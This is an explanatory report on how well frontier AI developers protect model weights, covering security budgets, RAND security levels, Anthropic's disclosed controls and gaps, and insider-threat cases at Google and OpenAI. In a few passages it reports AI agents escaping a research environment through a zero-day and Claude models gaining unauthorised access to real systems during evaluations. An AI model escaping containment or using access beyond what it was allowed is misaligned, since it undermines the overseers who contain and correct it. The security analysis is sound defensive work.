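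This suggests that Anthropic was hiring for security, but the article does not give the number of security jobs. "Security" is also ambiguous here, because Anthropic's positions focused partly on how models behave and on threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An expert on biological weapons may help stop a customer from misusing a model, but will probably not help stop someone from stealing it.

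Vacancies are a poor guide to a team's size even when the category is clear. A company with 200 security staff and no vacancies would appear to be doing nothing, while one that had just lost half its team might appear to be investing heavily. Some advertised jobs stay empty for months. Pierguido Iezzi, who discussed the study with Help Net Security, said its authors did not think they could build an equally rigorous dataset for other developers, because those companies publish their vacancies so differently.

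### Money for other organisations' defences

Developers also spend money helping other organisations defend themselves. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to Daybreak, a programme that gives approved defenders access to the company's advanced hacking models so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI announced a branch of the programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, on 3 September 2026.

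OpenAI may also benefit, because it relies on other companies' software. The agents in the incident that Glaese mentioned escaped partly through a previously unknown flaw in a third party's product. If an outside defender finds such a flaw first, everyone who uses the product becomes safer. But the commitment does not show how much OpenAI spends on guarding its own weights, and including it would greatly inflate an estimate of the company's security budget.

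### An illustrative calculation

Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The table shows how large a security budget would be at 0.5 per cent and 1 per cent of that figure. Both percentages are illustrative, and are neither industry averages nor estimates of Anthropic's actual spending.

The table also includes an estimated cost for the engineers Anthropic reassigned, assuming that each costs $500,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads and that the work lasted three months. The last column compares each sum with the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for a single operation by OC5, the strongest class of attacker.

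| Illustrative item | Calculation | Cost | Share of the attacker's $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at 0.5% of run rate | 0.005 × $81 billion | $405 million a year | 40.5% |
| Security at 1% of run rate | 0.01 × $81 billion | $810 million a year | 81% |
| 150 engineers for a quarter | 150 × $500,000 ÷ 4 | $18.75 million | 1.9% |

Stock awards could make the engineers much more expensive. At $1 million each per year, they would cost $37.5 million for the quarter. That is still less than 4 per cent of the attacker's budget, but well above the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, the kind that leading states carry out routinely.

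The reassignment was also cheap compared with the company's other costs. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. At the lower salary assumption, 150 engineers for a quarter cost about as much as nine hours of that spending. The features those engineers did not build may have been a bigger loss to the company than their wages.

A budget of 1 per cent would be more noticeable, at about $203 million a quarter. That would be more than a third of the $567 million operating loss that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). The company could still afford it, since a year's spending at this rate would use less than 1 per cent of the $107.3 billion it raised from its share offering and a related private sale.

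Estimating these budgets from run rate probably gives higher figures than a finance department would calculate. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualized. One per cent of that would be $680 million, compared with $810 million using run rate.

The comparison with the attacker also has limits. RAND's $1 billion pays for one operation lasting several years, while the hypothetical security budgets are annual. Over three years, a developer spending $810 million a year would spend $2.43 billion, more than twice as much as the attacker. But matching the attacker's budget wouldn't necessarily make a developer safe, because it has to protect every copy of its weights, every office and every employee against all attackers, and an attacker needs only one way in. The $1 billion also excludes the infrastructure and access that an OC5 attacker already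 has.

### Why spending is a weak measure of protection

Some of the most useful security measures cost little to buy, though they take engineering time and may annoy researchers. Anthropic's effort in the spring, for example, included withdrawing unnecessary standing access and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. A company that avoided such measures to keep its staff happy could spend ten times as much on security products as one that adopted them, and still be easier to steal from.

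Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where its models later gained unauthorised access to real systems. Nobody had assigned the 150 extra engineers to this problem.

Staff numbers are also becoming harder to interpret as AI takes over more of the work. At OpenAI, AI systems assess almost all initial security alerts before they reach a human analyst, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said one of the company's agents found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent an hour addressing them. A personal website is much simpler than a frontier developer's network, but a small team with such tools can clearly check more code than a team that size could a few years ago.

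The same tools give security teams more code to check. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to an amended share filing reported by Rai. From July to September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, so a security team that became ten times more productive could still fall behind.

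Security spending as a share of revenue can also fall when the spending itself has not changed. If Anthropic had a fixed security budget of $405 million a year, that would have been about 0.57 per cent of its run rate at the end of September and 0.5 per cent a month later. The company would seem to have cut security by an eighth, even though its staff and defences were the same.

A sudden increase in spending can also be a sign of past neglect. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about its security before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some left talks with top leaders and the board believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. If they were right, part of the effort in 2026 went to problems that OpenAI could have fixed years earlier, and it would have had less reason to reassign a quarter of its production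 engineers if it had done so.

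## How far do their defences fall short?

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. A company at SL3 can probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but not the hacking operations that leading states carry out routinely. The newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

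### What the rating rests on

The public has little to check this rating against. Accounts of the story by Daily Sabah, the Greek business site Newmoney and Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, leave out the assessors' names, when they did the work, which systems they examined and whether they tested any defences themselves. The rating covers both companies together, so one could be at SL3 and the other below it. Two competent assessors could also disagree about the same company.

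"Just below" is also vague. A company that had done everything except check the backgrounds of all its staff would be just below SL3. A generous assessor might say the same of a company with several larger gaps.

Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, was slightly harsher. Gupta quotes her as telling the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen is a former White House National Security Council official who now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It is unclear whether she took part in the assessments, so her view may not be independent of them.

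Newmoney summarises both companies' replies to the Financial Times. Anthropic said it had made exceptional efforts to protect its advanced models and had invested more in recent months. It called defence against state hackers a matter of national security that needs continuing cooperation between industry and governments. OpenAI said that protecting its model weights was among its highest priorities, and that it used several layers of defence along with its own most advanced AI systems. Neither company disputed the rating in these summaries, but this only weakly confirms it, because a company has little to gain from arguing publicly about which spies it could stop.

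In a talk on 30 May 2025, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were "just finishing SL2" and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. Thiergart stressed that the estimate was her own and that no public source stated it.

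If Thiergart's estimate and the December rating are both right, the two companies may have climbed about one level in eighteen months. At that pace they would reach SL5 at the end of 2029, the latest date in the task force's target. But her estimate described the whole industry. Each level is also much harder to reach than the one before, so the companies would probably take longer unless they sped up.

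### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic has described some of its own weaknesses in detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in February, sets out the protections it applies to its more capable models under the label ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two standards are different. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to protect its weights against most attackers, and it lists three groups that it does not expect to stop:

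- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic;
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's use of the word "sophisticated" is misleading because it covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no hacking experience qualifies if her job involves those systems.

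RAND's SL3, by contrast, should stop insiders with significant access. Anthropic could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3 on insiders. This supports Rosen's view that Anthropic has not fully reached SL3.

AI Lab Watch, which scrutinises AI companies' safety plans, argues that the exception also lets in outsiders, because many attackers can hack an insider. Several of Anthropic's controls address this. The company rejects sensitive requests from unapproved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on a hacker's own machine. It also makes privileged users of its cloud systems log in again every hour. These controls would do less against a hacker who had taken over an employee's laptop, because the requests would come from an approved device in an approved place. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its rule that a second employee must approve access to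 the weights.

AI Lab Watch also says that Anthropic added the exception for insiders at the last minute, presumably because it could not meet its earlier standard. That motive is a guess, but the exception narrows the standard whatever the reason.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day attacks were still out of scope, and the ten security controls that rud.is lists from the August report match the ten from February. The company's security push in the spring may have made each control much stronger, but it did not change which attackers Anthropic claims to be able to stop.

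In August, Anthropic also gave reasons why the problem could get worse. It keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each new site gives attackers another place to try. The company also expects models to improve faster than defences, which would give attackers better tools and a more valuable target.

### What the other developers have promised

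METR compared twelve developers' safety policies in December 2025 and found commitments on model weight security in eleven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Only the policy of Naver, a South Korean company, had none. This count is little guide to the strength of the commitments, and their wording varies a great deal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs "appropriate security controls" during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. AI Lab Watch found the High security standard too vague to test because OpenAI did not say which attackers the standard was meant to stop. It thought the standard's themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but it based that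 impression on a general text, not an inspection of OpenAI's systems.

At the time of that analysis, OpenAI had not yet defined its Critical security standard. The definition matters more now because OpenAI published a post on 1 September 2026 about the critical capabilities of its Astra model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more specific. It matches capability thresholds to levels of protection "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, so outsiders can at least compare them with RAND's list of measures. It recommends roughly SL4 for a model that can do AI research largely without human involvement, and roughly SL3 for a slightly less capable one. But Google DeepMind describes these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

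OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The version of Anthropic's policy that AI Lab Watch examined similarly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without them. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

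These clauses make some sense for a single company, because spending heavily to guard its own model protects the public less if a rival's equally dangerous model is easy to steal. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lead the others to lower their standards.

Meta and xAI set their thresholds differently. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which the company says it "may utilize" to manage risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's policy, but not for halting development. Conditions for halting development matter because spies can also steal unreleased models.

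### Which recommended measures are in place

In its May 2024 study, RAND identified seven measures that developers should prioritise. None was widely implemented at the time, but RAND judged that companies could achieve all seven within a year. The table lists these seven first, then covers physical sites and suppliers.

"Partly done" means the company describes something that covers only part of what RAND recommends. "Not listed" means the measure is not among the ten controls Anthropic has published. Those ten are highlights, so Anthropic may have others. Likewise, a missing row for OpenAI means only that the statements cited here do not cover that measure. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear because a promise in a safety policy is not evidence that the company has carried it out.

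| Recommended measure | Company | Status | What the company has disclosed | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | Anthropic | Partly done | Blocks storage of weights outside its security perimeter; gives no number of locations | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Let fewer people reach the weights | Anthropic | Partly done | A second employee must approve access; gives no number of people | Anthropic, February 2026 |
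| Harden access points against copying | Anthropic | Stated as done | Limits on outgoing data; gives no figure | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Hire outside red teams | Anthropic | Partly done | A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking its internal monitoring | rud.is, August 2026 |
| Hire outside red teams | OpenAI | Planned | Researchers from Cathedral Systems will look for weaknesses alongside staff | OpenAI, November 2026 |
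| Build independent layers of defence | Anthropic | Partly done | "Attempts to implement" layered defences; gives no number of layers | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Build independent layers of defence | OpenAI | Stated as done | Uses several layers; gives no number | Newmoney, December 2026 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | Anthropic | Partly done | Central monitoring; insiders with access to weight systems are out of scope | Anthropic, February 2026 |
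| Run an insider-threat programme | OpenAI | Partly done | Monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Use confidential computing | Anthropic | Not listed | None of the ten controls | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Secure physical sites | Anthropic | Planned | New goal for data-centre security | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Secure the software supply chain | Anthropic | Partly done | Only approved programs run on employee devices | Anthropic, February 2026 |
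| Secure the hardware supply chain | Anthropic | Not listed | None of the ten controls | Anthropic, February 2026 |

The table lists more gaps for Anthropic partly because Anthropic discloses more. A company that published nothing would have no gaps listed, even though its security might be much worse.

The numbers missing from developers' disclosures matter as much as the missing protections. RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, and a rule that two people must agree works very differently in a group of 20 than in a group of 2,000. Numbers also matter for limits on outgoing data. In February, Anthropic said its limits make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to notice, but that could mean a delay of a day or of several years.

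Anthropic has also redacted some caveats from its public reports. The February list has one marked redaction, in the entry on approval by a second employee. In August the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. It may have written more candid caveats for internal readers, or it may have found more exceptions. Either way, outsiders cannot tell how fully those six controls apply.

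A company can also be wrong about its own controls. According to rud.is, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for all traffic from its human-feedback vendors between May 2025 and April 2026. In that time, roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so nobody saw the warning signs. A later review of stored transcripts found no concerning misuse. These filters guard against misuse, not theft, but Anthropic could have sincerely reported them as "done" throughout those eleven months.

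### Physical sites

Anthropic plans for six kinds of attack: data theft, privilege escalation (gaining unauthorised permissions), physical attacks, and attacks on employee devices, suppliers and cloud systems. Yet none of its ten published controls concerns buildings, for which RAND recommends checkpoints and regular sweeps at SL3.

This omission is weak evidence that such protections are missing. Anthropic's list also leaves out encryption of stored weights, a basic SL2 measure that it almost certainly has. As of February, the company offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. When weights are stored in a cloud provider's data centre, the provider handles physical security. Anthropic's job is then to check how well the provider does this, which the ten controls do not cover either.

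The division of security work between Anthropic and its cloud providers is changing. On 19 October, Anthropic added a goal for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. It added another for platform security because it is running more of its software on bare-metal servers, which lack a cloud provider's software layer and so leave the customer with more of the work of securing them. "Platform security" usually refers to protecting the software that starts and controls a server before any ordinary program runs. An attacker who tampers with that software can be very hard to detect or remove.

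Strong security at one site does not protect copies of a model that run elsewhere. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US national-security customers, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work on accredited networks. In February, the most capable version of Claude Gov was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold commercially. A spy who wanted the model's abilities could look for a copy of Sonnet 4.5 that was easier to steal than the one in the classified cloud.

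Google and Meta have long run their own data centres, which may give them an advantage in security. Their safety policies are no evidence of how well they protect the specific machines that hold frontier models.

### Software and hardware suppliers

Anthropic lets only approved programs run on employee devices, which blocks malware however it arrives, including on a USB stick or through a fake update. RAND first recommends this kind of restriction at SL4, so Anthropic's laptop security appears to be ahead of the company's overall rating.

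Allowing only approved programs to run works less well when the malicious code is inside an approved program. A company that had approved a program containing the bitcoin-stealing package from RAND's 2018 example would have let the thief's code run too. To prevent this, the company would have to review the package itself or restrict what approved programs can do. Anthropic's published control also covers only employee devices, and the weights are on servers.

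Suppliers can create security problems even if they don't sell the company any software. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 used a flaw in a data-collection platform. Three later incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, began with what Anthropic called a misconfiguration in another company's evaluation environment. These were not failures of weight security, but they made it hard for Anthropic to claim that all its suppliers were as secure as it was. RAND's SL3 requires that level of security from any supplier that could reach sensitive material.

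Even a careful review of suppliers would miss some flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 partly through a zero-day in another company's product. RAND's extra layers of defence are meant to contain this kind of failure.

There is even less public information about hardware. A large American company probably meets RAND's SL3 rule about buying from reputable makers anyway. The code audits that RAND adds at SL4 are a much bigger step. Anthropic's new platform-security goal may lead to work of this kind.

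Thiergart thinks there is not enough time to avoid doubtful suppliers by moving the supply chain to the United States before the strongest protections are needed. She therefore wants compensating controls, which are defences that still hold if a component is compromised. Isolating the network is one example, because a backdoor in a chip is less useful to a spy if the chip cannot communicate with him.

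### Protection built into chips

Anthropic's employees already log in with hardware security keys tied to specific websites, so a fake login page cannot capture a usable password. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that hold model weights.

These measures restrict access to the developer's systems, but they do not protect the weights while a model is running. The weights are then in the AI chips' memory, where a hacker who controls the server may be able to read them without logging in as an employee. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by isolating the weights inside the chip.

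RAND listed confidential computing among the seven measures that companies could achieve within a year. This was optimistic, because the technology was not yet ready for production use. More than two years later, Anthropic's published controls still do not include it. Anthropic is only partly responsible, because existing chips do not meet the requirements in the SL5 draft.

The gap matters most for developers that rent computers, such as Anthropic. If the chips protected the weights from the machines around them, Anthropic could rely less on each provider's staff and building security. Until they do, every new provider adds people who might be able to access a running model.

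### Anthropic's goals for 2027

Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. The main security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is to achieve "a strong majority" of the security improvements on Anthropic's list by 1 July 2027.

Anthropic has redacted part of the roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Several thousand people could therefore notice if management quietly dropped an item. Outsiders will largely have to rely on Anthropic's own account of whether it has met the goal.

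A majority is also an odd target for security work. Anthropic explains in the roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right. If the list had, say, 50 items and the company finished 40, attackers could still target the other ten. Anthropic may well do the most important items first, but a count of finished items would not show that.

Anthropic seems to take the goal seriously. In May it postponed part of another security project, on working in isolated networks, from mid-May to the end of September because it judged that putting more people on these improvements would do more for safety. The company also says it tries not to weaken its goals simply because it cannot meet them.

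Timing is a bigger concern. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In its roadmap, it says it expects to have met most of its goals by then, and names several, such as comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development. "Leveling up" is not among those named, and its July deadline falls months later. If progress is as fast as Anthropic considers plausible, its models could become much more attractive to spies before it finishes the main programme for protecting them.

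Anthropic has built a prototype of a new defence it calls inference verification. The prototype works on Anthropic's live service and checks that answers came from a specific set of model weights. The check should reveal a mismatch if a saboteur replaced the model with an altered copy or changed its answers on the way out.

While building it, Anthropic also began digitally signing all the text that passes between its internal systems. A signature lets the receiving system detect whether the text has changed since the sender signed it. The signatures have caught one fault, which was extremely rare and harmless.

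That result is modest, but it shows that the system can detect a real error in normal operation. The prototype mainly protects against tampering, which RAND's levels do not measure, so it would not raise Anthropic's rating. In principle, it could also make it harder for a thief to smuggle the weights out a little at a time, hidden in ordinary-looking answers, because comparing those answers with what the model should have produced could expose the hidden data. It would not stop someone who copied the weights file directly.

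The roadmap also reports that Anthropic met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule, with an automated system that matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. That system attacks the filters on biological-weapons questions and does not test whether anyone could steal the model.

### Are the companies planning to do enough?

AI Lab Watch argues that it would still be too easy to steal from developers even if they fully carried out their published plans. It interprets those plans as amounting to SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI, and expects companies to fall short of even that. It thinks they should be able to reach SL5 by the time they have AI that makes their employees roughly ten times faster.

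If a rival can immediately steal a model that speeds up AI research, the developer loses its lead and has less room to slow down for safety, because the rival may not slow down. AI Lab Watch estimates that such a model would speed up overall progress only about threefold, since research also needs computing power, but even that would make the model valuable to a rival.

AI Lab Watch objects that companies are not preparing to implement SL5 later, which it thinks would probably take at least a couple of years, though it does not think they need SL5 today. It bases this on impressions from conversations with security specialists, but Thiergart and colleagues also say that buildings, chips and staff vetting need years of preparation.

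Anthropic was a partial exception to the charge, because it had promised in an earlier version of its policy to protect against theft by states once its models could dramatically accelerate AI development. AI Lab Watch doubted that Anthropic was on course to keep this promise by 2027. The company's admission in August and the rating in December suggest that those doubts were justified.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. It explained in its February risk report that it had found the old lists of required controls too rigid, though it kept the ASL-2 and ASL-3 labels. Its description of what it now expects to have ready for automated research includes inference verification, a trial version of a secure research environment and closer internal monitoring, but no promise to stop state hackers. The new plan has dates and named projects, which the old promise lacked, but it commits Anthropic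 to less.

AI Lab Watch also asked companies to state what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it. Doing so would cost much less than reaching SL5. Anthropic has done part of this by naming the attackers it cannot stop. It has also said that it believes no other frontier developer can stop them, which may be true but is hard for outsiders to confirm. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it has several layers of defence, but did not say which attackers they would keep out.

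## How do developers guard against theft and spying by their own staff?

Frontier developers have to give some staff access to their secrets, because those staff build the models. An insider-threat programme is a company's system for deciding who gets access to what, and for detecting when someone abuses it. Two criminal cases, one at Google and one at OpenAI, suggest which parts of such a programme matter most.

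### What an insider-threat programme consists of

In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a lawyer and former US Justice Department official, advised AI developers to start by listing their secrets and the people who can reach them. Google and Microsoft had already invested in counter-espionage for years, but Carlin said that some smaller companies he had advised had not thought about insiders at all.

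The next safeguard is vetting, in which an employer confirms an applicant's identity and looks for anything that would make the person easy to bribe, pressure or recruit, such as heavy debts or hidden ties to a foreign government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes the US government's stricter vetting of people who handle classified information. Officials judge them all against one set of guidelines and continue to vet them after they start work.

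Repeated checks matter because someone who was honest when hired can later become a threat. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells insider-risk software, said companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what the person does, so they can miss a threat that develops over time. His comments appeared in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

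Need-to-know rules limit each employee to the material their job requires. This reduces what any one person can steal and makes snooping easier to spot. If 3,000 people can open a folder, a snooper among them looks like any other user, but if only 30 have a reason to open it, an attempt by anyone else stands out.

Developers log who opens, copies and sends sensitive material. Anomaly-detection software compares each person's activity with their own past behaviour or with that of colleagues in similar jobs, and flags anything that looks unusual.

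Most alerts will be false, even with good software. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of them spies, and its software flags 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of honest staff each month. It would flag about 50 honest people and probably both spies, so fewer than one in 25 of the people flagged would be spies. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help, but the software would then usually miss more spies.

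Investigators have to look for innocent explanations before they accuse anyone, because an engineer who downloads a hundred files at midnight may have a deadline. If no innocent explanation holds up, the company must choose between cutting off access at once and watching for longer to collect evidence. Sometimes it can act before any theft, and Pistillo and colleagues cite US government guidance on engaging with people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act.

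When someone leaves, the company should withdraw their access, recover its devices and review what they recently copied. This is especially important for AI developers because their staff change jobs so often. xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential material, and Apple and OpenAI are in litigation over similar claims. These are civil claims by companies against competitors and former staff, so they are weaker evidence of theft than a conviction.

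Developers also teach employees what an approach by a spy might look like and whom to tell about it. Employees need to be able to report a strange conversation, or a colleague's odd behaviour, without fearing for their jobs.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputers Google uses to train AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

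During the same period, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and by about December 2022 he was joining its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

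Prosecutors said Ding didn't tell Google about either company. They also said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

US authorities arrested Ding in March 2024. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury found him guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage is the more serious offence because it requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

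In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would help the Chinese government. The US Department of Justice had cited Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote of wanting to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities". But Ding applied late in 2023, months after the uploads ended, which may explain why the application was not enough to prove his intent during the uploads.

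The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. News reports still sometimes say he stole for China, which goes further than the remaining convictions.

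### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and the company concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and contacts with governments. Alfozan, the Saudi national arrested in the case, had no authority to use the room, but security cameras had filmed him near it on several dates.

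OpenAI then installed a camera inside the room. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to court papers cited in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. He left a bag in another room the same day, and staff who opened it found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The company told reporters it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

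Prosecutors have since made much broader allegations. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings on the engineer's laptop. These allegedly covered dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports prosecutors' claim that he also made AI-generated transcripts and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox.

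Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They suggest that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as merely an overly curious tinkerer.

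A judge at first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk, but later released him on a $1 million bond. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that a trial is expected in January. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

OpenAI found the recorder within about two days. But if the recordings date from throughout September, most of them must have come from another device or from an earlier visit with the same one. In that case, OpenAI missed about three weeks of eavesdropping.

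### Which controls could have caught them sooner

The table compares the parts of an insider-threat programme with the two cases. The Alfozan column assumes that the prosecutors' account is correct. That account includes a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", to which he had access according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

| Control | Ding at Google | Alfozan at OpenAI |
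|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The hiring check came three years before the copying; a later check might have found his Chinese companies | A later check might have raised his contacts with Saudi officials |
| Need-to-know rules | Little help with files his job required | Could have kept executives' meetings and the Saudi folder out of his reach |
| Logs | Uploads to a personal account for almost a year | Searches about rooms and visitors from 17 August |
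| Physical security | Someone used his badge while he was in China | A camera in the room, or more frequent searches for devices |
| Exit review | Came after the copying had ended | Not relevant, because he still worked there |
| Reports by colleagues | The intern could have reported the badge request | Colleagues could have asked why he kept appearing near the room |

Monitoring outgoing files would probably have stopped Ding soonest. He uploaded 1,000 files over 49 weeks, or about 20 a week, so an alarm for unusually large transfers might never have gone off. An alarm based on the destination could have caught the first upload, but only if it distinguished Google's own accounts from an employee's personal one. Ding used a Google service, so software that blocked only other companies' cloud storage would have let his files through.

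The earliest warning in Alfozan's case was in the search logs. Between 17 August and 16 September, he allegedly used an internal AI tool to ask where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room that day. He also asked about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to The Indian Express. The first of these searches came six weeks before he allegedly installed the recorder.

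The pattern in those searches is easy to see now, but at the time any one of them could have come from an engineer who needed a room or took an interest in his home country. Thoroughly inspecting the executive conference rooms every few days would have been more dependable, because a recorder wrapped in toilet paper has no innocent explanation. OpenAI found the recorder in a routine check, so it was already inspecting rooms, but perhaps not often enough.

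Investigators also have to act before a suspect leaves the country. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom, and he received a 42-month sentence. Prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar conduct, but he left the United States before they could charge him. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His lawyer denied that he was planning to flee and pointed to a US naturalisation interview in November.

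Two cases are a small and skewed sample, because court records omit thieves who are never caught. Ding copied files to an account in his own name, and Alfozan allegedly left his wallet in a bag with a recorder. A trained intelligence officer would be more careful than that.

### What the companies do now

OpenAI's training covers both carelessness and deliberate recruitment. Staff learn not to wear the company logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. Trainers also warn about seduction, using the story of spies who sent one attractive visitor after another to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. People familiar with the training described it to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic and Google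 staff have received similar warnings.

This training is mainly for honest people whom a spy might trick. It would do little to deter an employee who had already decided to steal, though it might make colleagues more alert. That could help, since colleagues had noticed warning signs in many of the convictions the Defense Department studied.

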